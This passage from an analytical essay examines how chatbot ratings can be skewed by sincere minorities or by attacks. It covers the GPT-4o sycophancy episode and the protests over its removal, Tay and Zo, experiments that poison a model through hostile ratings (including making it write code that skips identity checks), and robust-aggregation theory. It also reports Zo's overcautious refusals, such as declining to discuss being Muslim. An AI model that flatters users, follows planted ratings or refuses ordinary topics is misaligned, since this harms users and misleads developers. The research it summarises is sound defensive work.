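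The main weakness of this research is that it relies on simulation. Real users may reward harm less consistently, and the researchers call their smoking set-up unrealistic. The result about the 2% requires only a few people to behave in roughly this way, which is plausible, but the experiment can't show how often a deployed chatbot would encounter or recognise them.

The experiment used models that newer systems have long surpassed. Later evidence from real users, including the GPT-4o update, supports part of its findings. In Meta's 2025 test on live users, giving heart reactions more weight brought more hearts but lower helpfulness scores. Both cases suggest that rewarding users' approval can damage a model in other ways, but neither shows a model singling out vulnerable people, so the evidence for that most worrying result still comes from simulated users. Newer models are presumably better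 at guessing what a user is like, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information to guess from.

A developer could remove every bot, brigade and purchased account from its data and still have this problem. OpenAI didn't blame attackers for the April update, and the vulnerable users in the simulation were rating sincerely. Comparing raters with the majority wouldn't have helped in April either if most users liked the flattering answers. Williams and colleagues' filter had some success because it screened answers regardless of who had rated them. To build a filter like that, someone has to decide what is good for users apart from what they click.

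### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, a little over three months after withdrawing the update, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users accused the company of ignoring what they valued and protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described the loss of a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reported that chief executive Sam Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. He also said that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep older models.

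On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It added that the August feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Protests grew again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) reported over 21,000 signatures on a petition for the model's return, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on users making their own substitutes.

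Studies of the protest found mixed motives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Some posts also complained about the loss of choice. Of these, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment.

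Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied a much longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Posts could count under two headings. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are still at an early stage, so small differences between these figures mean little.

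Neither study can show what ChatGPT users as a whole wanted. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of nearly ten posts per account. Everyone in both samples had chosen to post under a hashtag that called for keeping the model.

### A democratic correction or an intense minority

The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 resembled a democratic correction in several ways. OpenAI had made a decision that affected many people without consulting them, and when they objected, it admitted a mistake and changed course. The protesters also knew things that OpenAI didn't, such as which creative projects depended on the old model. Bringing GPT-4o back had little effect on other users, because nobody had to choose it. Preference tuning, by contrast, changes the model that everyone shares.

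But the pressure also came from a small group. OpenAI credited the reversal to "a subset" of its paying users. People who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to start a hashtag, so we can't infer their number from the volume of protest. The protest also had some influence on everyone else, because OpenAI used the same complaints when it designed the personalities of later models.

The 0.1% figure doesn't establish how small the group was. Free users had lost GPT-4o in August 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*, and Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) confirms that only paying subscribers could pick a model. If one user in twenty subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o in place of the default. Wu recounts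 that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model regardless of the user's selection, which made GPT-4o less useful to the people most attached to it. Still, even 2% is a small minority, and nothing published suggests that most subscribers wanted GPT-4o.

A small group can be right about its own needs, so we can't judge from the number of protesters whether GPT-4o was good for them. OpenAI had doubts, and according to Wu, it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. On that view, the protest is partly a result of the model's training and is poor evidence of the model's value. The warning may apply to some users,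 but it doesn't explain the complaints about lost work or lack of notice. It would also be too convenient for a company to treat users' loyalty to a product as proof that they are wrong.

Better evidence would show separately how many people wanted GPT-4o, how strongly they wanted it and whether it was good for them. A survey of randomly chosen subscribers could measure the first two, especially if it asked what they would give up to keep the model. Blind comparisons, in which people don't know which model they are using, would show whether they preferred GPT-4o's answers or just its name and familiarity.

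OpenAI could have tested whether GPT-4o served its users' interests by letting a random half of the people who wanted to keep it do so for some months. It could then have compared the two groups' mood, work and time spent with other people, and asked them whether they were glad of the outcome. If those who kept GPT-4o did better, they would have a good claim to keep it as an option, however few they were. If they did worse and came to regret keeping it, the protest would be another case of users being satisfied with a model that didn't serve their interests. The result would be hardest to interpret if they did worse by every outside measure but were still glad to have it.

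On the present evidence, the protest was partly a correction to how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and partly pressure from a minority to keep the model. The case for a correction is the stronger one. In August people suddenly lost a tool they relied on, without notice, whereas in February they had two weeks' warning and newer models that OpenAI had adjusted in response to their complaints. The case that the public wanted GPT-4o itself is much weaker.

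The April update and the August removal also went wrong in opposite ways. In April, users' ratings favoured the launch, while a few experts had doubts that proved correct. In August, OpenAI judged GPT-5 better in most ways and missed what some users valued in GPT-4o. Expert testers can notice a fault that people enjoy, but they may not know how other people rely on the old model. It would make sense for a developer to delay a change while it investigates a serious warning from either group. In both cases, the useful warnings came from testers and protesters who explained in words what bothered them.

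## What Tay and later experiments show about manipulation

Sincere users can damage a model by accident, and other people do it on purpose. The usual example of deliberate damage is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after 16 hours because Twitter users had got it to post racist messages. We need to know which ratings count as manipulation before we can judge what Tay shows about ratings.

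### What counts as manipulation

A rating is manipulative if the rater gives it to change how the model behaves and would give it whether or not it matched their own judgment of the output. Wanting to change the model isn't enough. A nurse who clicks thumbs-down on a wrong dose hopes that the chatbot will stop recommending it, which is what the button is for. One test is whether the rater would have clicked differently if they had held the opposite opinion of the output. The nurse would have clicked thumbs-up if the dose had been correct, but a manipulator would have clicked the same way.

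A lone troll who gives a thumbs-up to every insult in the hope of ruining the chatbot is manipulating the feedback, because the troll doesn't care whether any particular insult is a good answer. But someone who does it because they find the insult funny is rating sincerely, and so is a bigot who likes a bigoted answer. A developer may still have good reason to discard sincere ratings like these because of what they would teach the model.

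In a brigade, an organiser might tell 500 people to click thumbs-down on any answer that praises a certain politician. Those who obey without caring what the answers say are manipulating the model. Others may read the answers and dislike them, and their ratings are sincere even though their clicks look the same. Because a brigade can contain both manipulative and sincere ratings, the definition of manipulation applies to each rating separately.

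Sybil accounts are harder to classify. A person who uses 50 accounts to click thumbs-down on the same answer may honestly dislike it. But the developer treats each account as a separate person, so one person's opinion is counted 50 times. The 49 extra ratings are manipulative even if the first one is honest, because they don't reflect anyone else's judgment. Someone who rates different conversations from a work account and a home account isn't duplicating a rating in this way.

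A sincere user can also exaggerate. Suppose nine people give an answer an average of four stars, and a tenth thinks it deserves three. An honest rating would lower the average to 3.9, but a one-star rating would lower it to 3.7, tripling that person's effect. The one-star rating overstates how strongly they disagree with the average, though they do think the answer is worse. Under the definition this is manipulation, since they would give one star to anything they thought worse than the average, but it is mild, and many people wouldn't regard it as cheating. A thumbs button prevents this exaggeration within a single click because it records only the direction of an opinion.

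Suppose that a forum for deaf people openly asks its members to give honest ratings of a chatbot's advice about hearing aids. The members are coordinating and hope to change the model, but this is not manipulation because their ratings depend on what they think of each answer. The forum's request resembles a campaign that urges people to vote without telling them whom to vote for.

Coordination affects who rates, when they rate and which answers they look at. A rating is sincere if it follows the rater's own judgment. The forum members rate sincerely even though they coordinate, while the lone troll's ratings are insincere.

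Honest coordination can still make ratings less representative. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are deaf and 1% of users normally rate its answers, deaf users give about one rating in ten. If a forum gets 30 deaf users to rate and other users still give nine ratings, deaf users give 30 of the 39. A developer that wants its ratings to represent all users could give each of those 30 less weight, though it might choose not to when the answers are about hearing aids. Either way, it would have no grounds for calling the campaign an attack.

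The definition depends on motive, which a developer can't see. Hilel and colleagues describe the threat as "malicious but protocol-compliant user feedback". Such an attacker uses the rating button as the developer intended, so the developer has no rule violation to look for.

### Tay's 16 hours

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, describes Tay as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

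Within a day, Tay had denied the Holocaust, expressed support for genocide and abused a woman by name, as the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) recounts. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, when Microsoft suspended the account after 16 hours.

In a Thursday statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday, Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. According to Lee, Microsoft had built filters, studied how different groups of users interacted with Tay and stress-tested it, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee didn't say in the post what the oversight was, how many people took part or how Microsoft knew that they had coordinated.

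Many of Tay's offensive tweets were users' own words, which it posted when they told it to repeat after them. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes this as a function that Microsoft had programmed, although it isn't publicly known whether the ability was built in or learned. Other tweets were not repetitions, such as its answer "It was made up" when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

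Nobody outside Microsoft knows how Tay produced answers like that one. The Future of Life Institute says that Tay analysed the tweets it received and incorporated their language. It might have stored users' sentences and reused them, adjusted its parameters, or drawn on text it had before the launch. This matters for shared models because a system that only repeats a user's sentence embarrasses the company but needn't affect the next conversation, while one that learns the sentence can repeat it to everybody. Without Microsoft's records, we can't tell how much of Tay's behaviour came from the public changing a shared system and how much from individual users dictating tweets.

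It is also unclear how many of the people involved were manipulating Tay in the sense defined above. Some presumably wanted to see a large company's chatbot say something appalling and would have used any slur that worked. Others may have believed what they wrote.

Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets before it took Tay offline. Some journalists suspected that Microsoft staff were also editing Tay's replies, because Tay gave different people almost identical answers in support of gender equality. A #JusticeForTay campaign protested against the alleged editing, which it saw as the company overruling the users who had taught Tay. Supporters of open feedback make a similar complaint about filtering, but Tay is an awkward case for them because Microsoft was overruling users to remove racist abuse.

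### Why ratings differ from what Tay learned from

Tay took its material from messages, not ratings. Someone who sends a chatbot a message chooses every word, whereas a rater can only approve or disapprove of what the model has already written, so a troll who wants the model to use a slur first has to get it to write one. Ratings also usually change the model only at its next round of training, which gives the developer time to test the result, while Tay's users saw their effect at once. This delay offers less protection as training speeds up. Cursor, for example, can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, less than a third of the time Tay was online.

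One disadvantage of ratings for the developer is that nobody else can see them. Journalists could read Tay's tweets and the messages that prompted them, but when a chatbot changes because of thumbs-up clicks, outsiders see only the new answers.

### Xiaoice and Zo

Before Tay, Microsoft had launched a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014, and Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to Xiaoice when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Xiaoice's success led Microsoft to try something similar in what Lee called "a radically different cultural environment".

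Xiaoice had operated for more than a year without a major public incident when Tay failed in a day, so an open channel does not always attract a successful attack. But the comparison can't show why Xiaoice fared better, because the two chatbots had different users, languages and platforms and operated under different laws. Many of Xiaoice's users went to it for comfort, while Tay gave trolls a public audience for whatever they got it to post. Xiaoice also had trouble in 2017, when it went offline for a time, and afterwards it avoided politically sensitive phrases.

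Microsoft made Zo, Tay's successor in English, much more cautious and released it in December 2016. A writer for Quartz chatted with Zo for over a year and found that certain words ended the conversation. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened, but it responded to "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" by saying it had no interest in discussing religion, or with a similar refusal. It accepted a mention of going to church on Sunday but not a mention of a song played at a bar mitzvah. If the writer persisted, Zo left the conversation.

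A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that the company used "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation". Quartz observed that trolls had used nearly all the blocked subjects against Tay. Microsoft declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" was among them. Shortly after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became somewhat more tolerant of a few terms, such as the names of Middle Eastern countries, but still refused to discuss the others.

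The article is an opinion piece based on one person's informal tests, so it doesn't show how often Zo turned people away. The paired sentences are still good evidence of the fault, because they differ only in the mention of being Muslim. Zo's developers had apparently treated a word as a sign of hostility, so Zo also turned away people who used the word to describe themselves. The restrictions didn't stop all offensive remarks either. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a reporter that the Quran was violent.

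Zo's failure was also much less visible than Tay's. A racist tweet made headlines within hours, but nobody else saw the cold reply a Muslim teenager got in a private chat. A company that learns mainly from public embarrassment will therefore restrict a chatbot quickly after an attack but be slow to notice which users the restrictions exclude.

### The argument from Tay

Critics of open feedback can draw an argument from Tay with three premises:

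1. A channel that lets anyone influence a public chatbot attracts people who want to misuse it.
2. A few such people can do serious harm.
3. The harm is fast and public, so the developer can't wait for other users to correct it.

They conclude that people should have to earn influence over a chatbot before their input counts.

Evidence beyond Tay supports the claim that open channels attract attackers. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that trolls had organised on the message board 4chan several times to corrupt the chatbot Mitsuku. They failed because a human had to approve anything that Mitsuku retained for all its users. Xiaoice shows that an attack may not come quickly, but a developer of a famous chatbot would be unwise to count on avoiding one.

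Tay is weaker evidence that a few people can manipulate an AI system. One person could make it post an offensive tweet by telling it to repeat the words. But Microsoft's phrase "a subset of people" could mean 20 or 2,000, and nobody has shown how many it took to change what Tay told other users.

Tay did its harm quickly and publicly. Harm from manipulated ratings would probably be slower, which would give the developer more time to respond, but it could be harder to notice. For example, a chatbot that recommends one company's products slightly too often wouldn't cause an immediate outcry.

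Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if judging people is the best way to limit the harm. A developer can instead limit what any user can change. If Microsoft had removed Tay's ability to repeat messages on command, it would have prevented many of the offensive tweets without deciding whom to trust.

### Whether Tay was a design failure

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, hold Microsoft responsible. They argue that any software that changes through its interactions with the public has this sort of vulnerability. Its developers can't be confident about how it will behave, so they should expect surprises and take precautions before release. On this view, shutting Tay down quickly doesn't excuse Microsoft, because the company acted only after the harm. Miller and colleagues also find it unclear whether Microsoft was reacting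 to the tweets or to the public's objections to them.

They think people should have monitored Tay closely, especially on the first day, and that this would have kept the public from seeing any of its offensive behaviour. The attackers would then have had no audience and would not have known whether they had succeeded. This was feasible at Tay's scale. At 100 tweets a minute, nine reviewers working at once could have read everything before it appeared, if each tweet took five seconds to check. The same method would be far more expensive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

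Microsoft had taken some precautions. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that Tay had prepared replies on some sensitive political topics, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold in 2014. But a user could still supply offensive words about any other topic.

Lee disagrees with Miller and colleagues about how a developer should find such weaknesses. Lee wrote that Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that AI developers need to work with many people, often in public. Miller and colleagues answer that an experiment needs a controlled environment and volunteer subjects. They want something like the boards that review university research on human subjects, and they think such a board would probably have objected to Tay. Their objection to experimenting on an unsuspecting public is sound, but volunteers may be too cooperative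 to reveal how trolls behave. Microsoft's user studies with diverse groups didn't find the fault. A controlled test would have to include people whose job was to attack the system.

The design-failure reply rebuts the claim that Tay's users alone were to blame, but it is weaker as a defence of open feedback. If learning software always has this vulnerability, a better design can reduce the danger but can't remove it. Miller and colleagues also suggest that Tay might have avoided learning objectionable speech if it could have judged the credibility of the people writing to it, which is close to the view that users must earn influence.

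Both sides therefore agree that a developer needs some check between the public and a shared system. They can still disagree about whether to check the people who send input or the changes that the input produces. The Tay case can't show which is better, because Tay had too little of either kind of check.

### Experiments with hostile ratings

Hilel and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do similar damage with ratings. Like an ordinary user, their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers but couldn't edit the answers or the training data. Their main tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available language model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them hostile and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' ratings.

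In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. Hilel and colleagues then asked the model to choose between a false statement about the animal and a correct statement that no such species existed. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test changed little, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the attack.

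A model picking at random between two options would be wrong half the time. The 51% result therefore means the model had stopped distinguishing truth from falsehood on this question, and at 65% it had come to favour the falsehood.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animals and false financial news, the model went back to its original answers in tests with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. Nearly all developers would notice if half of their ratings came from an attack.

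Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded code that skipped a standard check on a website's identity, an omission that can let criminals intercept data. With the usual 2,000 examples, 10% of them hostile, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned with a new claim. If so, an attacker who encourages bad behaviour a model is already capable of is a more realistic danger than one who teaches it an elaborate falsehood.

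The result also depended on the training method. Most of the tests used the method described earlier, which trains directly on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the attack had an effect of about 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hilel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below 51%. The attack can work on more than one method, though the size of its effect may vary a great deal.

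### Why more ordinary ratings gave little protection

The experiments suggest that honest users' feedback may not outweigh a small attack, because the number of hostile examples mattered much more than their share of the total. In the tests with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any attack and about 81% after an attack with the usual mix of examples. It still chose the false headline 73% of the time when the researchers mixed 100 hostile examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, so that about 1% of the data was hostile.

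Hilel and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the hostile ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other things and so don't push back. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose $h$ hostile ratings support a false claim, $c$ honest ratings oppose it and $N$ ratings concern unrelated subjects. If the model can tell the subjects apart, the approval it learns for the claim is roughly

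$$\frac{h}{h+c}$$

The formula doesn't include unrelated ratings, so 100 hostile ratings with no opposition give 100% approval whether $N$ is 900 or 10,000. If 300 honest users reject the same claim, approval falls to 25%. Real training doesn't separate subjects this cleanly, because they all share the same parameters, but the calculation shows why a large total number of ratings can be poor protection against manipulation.

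The experiments increased $N$ but did not test the effect of raising $c$, so they do not show whether honest users could correct an attack on a subject that many of them rate. It is plausible that they could correct a false claim about a famous politician. They are much less likely to correct one about a small company or an obscure piece of software, where the attacker may be the only person rating. Open feedback could therefore protect popular subjects reasonably well while leaving others exposed.

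### What the simulation leaves open

The simulated developer accepted every rating, used no filters or trust weights, and didn't test the model for the attacker's claims before releasing it. The experiments show what can happen if a developer does nothing to protect itself. They can't show how many hostile ratings would get past a commercial filter, how many accounts an attacker would need, or whether a few hundred ratings would noticeably change a model many times larger. The researchers chose the 10% share of hostile ratings, so it is not an estimate of how common attacks are.

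Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and that they tried only a limited set of examples. They contacted major developers about the weakness. Their results don't establish that any chatbot now in use is vulnerable, but they are a good reason for a developer to test its own system with planted ratings. Such a test would resolve most of the uncertainty about that system.

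Neither their study nor the accounts of Tay and Zo report a confirmed case of brigading against the rating buttons of a chatbot in public use. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers don't publish their ratings and a successful brigade might look like a change in public taste. But without a confirmed case, the argument for strict filters rests on attacks through other channels and on laboratory results. The clearest public example of ratings probably making a widely used chatbot worse is still the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI didn't blame on attackers.

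## Why a sincere minority and an attack can look the same

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to correct the mistakes in a message, and it changes "the car needs washed" to "the car needs to be washed". Of the 1,000 accounts that rate this answer, 900 click thumbs-up and 100 click thumbs-down. The 100 might belong to people from Scotland or western Pennsylvania, where "needs washed" is ordinary English, or they might all belong to one person who sells a rival grammar checker and wants to make this one worse.

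In the dialect case, the 100 ratings should lower the answer's score, because 100 people honestly dislike it. With ratings coded as +1 and −1, the average is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. In the attack case, the developer should ignore the 100 ratings, and the average of the rest is 1. The list of 1,000 ratings is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only this list must treat them alike. A random rule doesn't help either, because it would discount the 100 ratings with the same probability in both cases. A score of 0.9 would limit the error to 0.1 but would be wrong in both cases.

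The same accounts' ratings of other answers might help distinguish a sincere minority from an attack, unless the attacker has copied how dialect speakers rate. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out that where there is no clear right answer, a manipulator can always claim to be honest. They add that discarding a person's data as an outlier may be unethical, since it can mean rejecting a minority's view.

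### Which mistake to risk

A developer that can't tell the two cases apart has to decide which mistake would be worse. Let $q$ be the probability that the 100 ratings are an attack, $A$ the harm from accepting an attack, and $M$ the harm from ignoring a sincere minority. Keeping the ratings has an expected harm of $qA$, and discounting them has an expected harm of $(1-q)M$. Discounting is therefore right when

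$$qA>(1-q)M$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.2. If $A=3M$, the expected harm is $0.6M$ from keeping the ratings and $0.8M$ from discounting them, so the developer should keep them. If $A=5M$, keeping them gives an expected harm of $M$ and discounting them still gives $0.8M$, so the developer should discount them. Two developers with the same evidence can therefore reach opposite decisions, without either reasoning incorrectly, if they disagree about how bad the harms are.

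The harms also depend on the subject. An attacker who gets the chatbot to leave "needs washed" uncorrected does little damage, but telling people that their normal speech is a mistake insults them and makes the tool less useful to them. $A$ is therefore probably smaller than $M$. But suppose the 100 accounts reject a piece of code because it includes a security check. Removing the check could expose many people to theft, while keeping it only annoys some honest programmers. With the same 900 to 100 split and the same $q$, it is now better to discount the 100 ratings.

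The developer can't work out $q$ from the ratings, because a sincere minority and an attack would produce exactly the same ones. It has to estimate $q$ from how common attacks are, and developers publish little about this. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Fake accounts are therefore a realistic worry, but this figure doesn't show what share of unusual chatbot ratings come from them. The developer's policy also changes $q$. If the developer discounts every unusual group, attackers have less reason to try, and the people it discounts are then more likely to be sincere.

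The rule adds up everyone's losses without tracking who bears them. The same dialect speakers may lose every time, on grammar, speech recognition and jokes. A developer that thinks repeated losses to one group are worse than the same losses spread across all users should set $M$ higher.

A compromise is to keep the 100 ratings at a reduced weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If harm is proportional to the error in the weight, the expected harm is $qAw+(1-q)M(1-w)$. This is a straight line in $w$, so a compromise is never better than the better of the two extremes. If large errors are disproportionately harmful, for example if harm grows with the square of the error, the best weight is

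$$w=\frac{(1-q)M}{qA+(1-q)M}$$

With $q=0.2$, this is 0.57 for $A=3M$ and 0.44 for $A=5M$. Partial weighting makes the choice less abrupt, but the decision still depends on how the developer values the two harms.

### What the median ignores

Some methods limit the effect of any small group without estimating $q$. Suppose ten people rate an answer on a scale from −10 to +10. Six give it +1 and four give it −10. The mean is (6 − 40)/10 = −3.4. The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is +1.

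If the four are attackers, the median is the better summary, because they can't lower it further by giving −10 instead of 0. But if the four followed the chatbot's advice and became ill, the median leaves out the most important thing about the answer. It resists a small group of attackers by discounting any small group that disagrees, including a sincere one. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the median is the majority's choice, so the 100 ratings in the grammar example would have no effect on it.

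Developers can apply the same idea to whole models. The geometric median of several points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. As *RobustFSM* (2025) explains, up to half of the points can be corrupted in any way and the geometric median stays within a bounded distance of the honest ones. With a mean, a single point that is far enough away can move the result anywhere.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this difference with models that recognise handwritten digits. Ten honest participants had 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the shared model to read every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. When the shared model was in effect an average of the participants' models, the attacker succeeded with only 2,000 fabricated images. The attack failed when the researchers instead used a rule closely related to the geometric median.

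This was a favourable test for the median because honest people agree about digits, so ignoring an outlier doesn't discard a sincere opinion. By contrast, people rating a chatbot often sincerely disagree, yet standard reward models treat annotators as interchangeable, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes.

### Robust learning when honest people differ

Computer scientists call participants "Byzantine" if they may send a shared system anything. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on learning from groups that include Byzantine participants. Learning can be made secure when the honest participants are a majority and all supply plenty of the same kind of data. But language models learn from people who differ, sometimes trivially, as when each user completes "my name is" differently, and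 sometimes on politics or health.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a proof that makes the two-case argument exact. Suppose a developer wants the average rating of the honest raters and knows that 100 of the 1,000 are attackers, but not which. If the attackers gave the 100 thumbs-down, the honest average is 1. If they are hiding among the thumbs-up, the honest raters gave 800 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and their average is 700/900, or about 0.78. These averages are 0.22 apart, so whatever score the developer chooses will be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the two situations. For $f$ attackers among $N$ raters whose ratings can lie up to $\Delta$ from zero, the worst-case error is at least

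$$\frac{f\,\Delta}{N-f}$$

Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce this minimum if the share of attackers stays the same. With 400 attackers among the 1,000, the minimum rises to 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The bound is larger for a large model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, the squared error is at least about a million, which is a distance of about 1,000. The calculation assumes that honest users' contributions can lie about a million from the centre on the same scale, so the error is about 0.1% of the possible spread, the same as the share of malicious users. The distance between two models' parameters is also a poor guide to how differently they would answer a question. The theorem proves that some error is unavoidable, but it doesn't prove that the resulting chatbot would be bad.

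A common definition of robustness puts all of this error on the minority, because it permits less error the more honest participants agree, and none when they agree completely. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that if a rule must tolerate 100 attackers among 1,000 participants, and 900 participants send the same value, the rule must output exactly that value. This is because those 900 might be all the honest participants. In the grammar example, the score would be 1 even if there were no attackers and the true average were 0.8. A developer that prepares for 100 attackers when there are none can therefore end up ignoring the ratings of 100 honest people.

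Other results support this. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) covers a broad class of robust methods. When honest inputs are in the majority, these methods recover the honest average exactly if those inputs are identical. If the honest inputs differ, the error is limited only by how much they vary. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues found in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that when participants' data differ, the share of attackers that learning can withstand falls below the usual limit of one half. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that no method can guarantee anything when half the participants are attackers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that generative AI makes fake accounts so easy to run that attackers may not stay a minority.

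These theorems don't apply directly to a chatbot's ratings. They concern averages of numbers or fairly simple models, and in many of them attackers can send arbitrary updates to the model instead of clicks. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that bad data can do as much harm as bad updates, but only for models whose training has no misleading local optimum. For neural networks, their theory covers only the training of the last layer. Still, the basic problem that a sincere minority and attackers can submit identical ratings arises even in a simple average.

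### When a majority exaggerates

Majorities can manipulate too. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studied a method proposed for the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The survey data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) contained over 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. The method uses each person's choices to infer how much weight they give to features such as the victims' ages, then averages these weights across everyone.

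Feffer and colleagues imagine two groups that each agree internally. Each group's weights form an arrow whose direction represents what the group cares about, and the car follows the average arrow. Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the cases on which the groups disagree, and the shortfall grows as the disagreement deepens. A minority of 30% would win about 26% of these cases if the two arrows are at right angles, but only 13% if they are 150 degrees apart.

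Things get worse when people exaggerate. The minority can overstate how much it differs from the majority to pull the average its way. The majority can then exaggerate in the opposite direction and, because it has more members, cancel the pull completely. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Such a point doesn't always exist when the groups are nearly opposed and close in size. The majority's members don't need to conspire, since each has the same reason to exaggerate.

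A filter that flags small, unusual groups would miss this kind of manipulation, because the majority is exaggerating and the minority would look like the outliers.

Taking the median of each weight separately stops any individual from gaining by exaggeration. But with two groups, the median is always the majority's value, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and applies that person's preferences to everybody. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of winning. However, one draw could leave millions of people with a stranger's odd priorities, and economists have long complained that the method leaves too much to chance. Researchers are still interested in it, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as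 its main example of a rule under which lying brings no benefit.

### The cost of removing the incentive to lie

Random dictatorship is crude, so it is natural to look for a better rule that also makes honesty the best policy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that any such rule can perform very badly. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. If $J_i$ is how much rater $i$ truly likes the resulting model, the condition is

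$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\text{honest report})\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\text{any other report})\right]$$

for every rater and every set of reports by the others.

Existing methods fail this test. The proof gives a small example with two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. Ann cares only about brevity and Bob only about warmth. One answer scores ½ on both, and another scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. The total satisfaction is 1 for the balanced answer and ¾ for the brief one, so a method that maximises the total picks the balanced answer. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, the balanced answer's apparent total falls to ½ and the method picks the brief answer. Ann's true satisfaction then rises from ½ to ¾.

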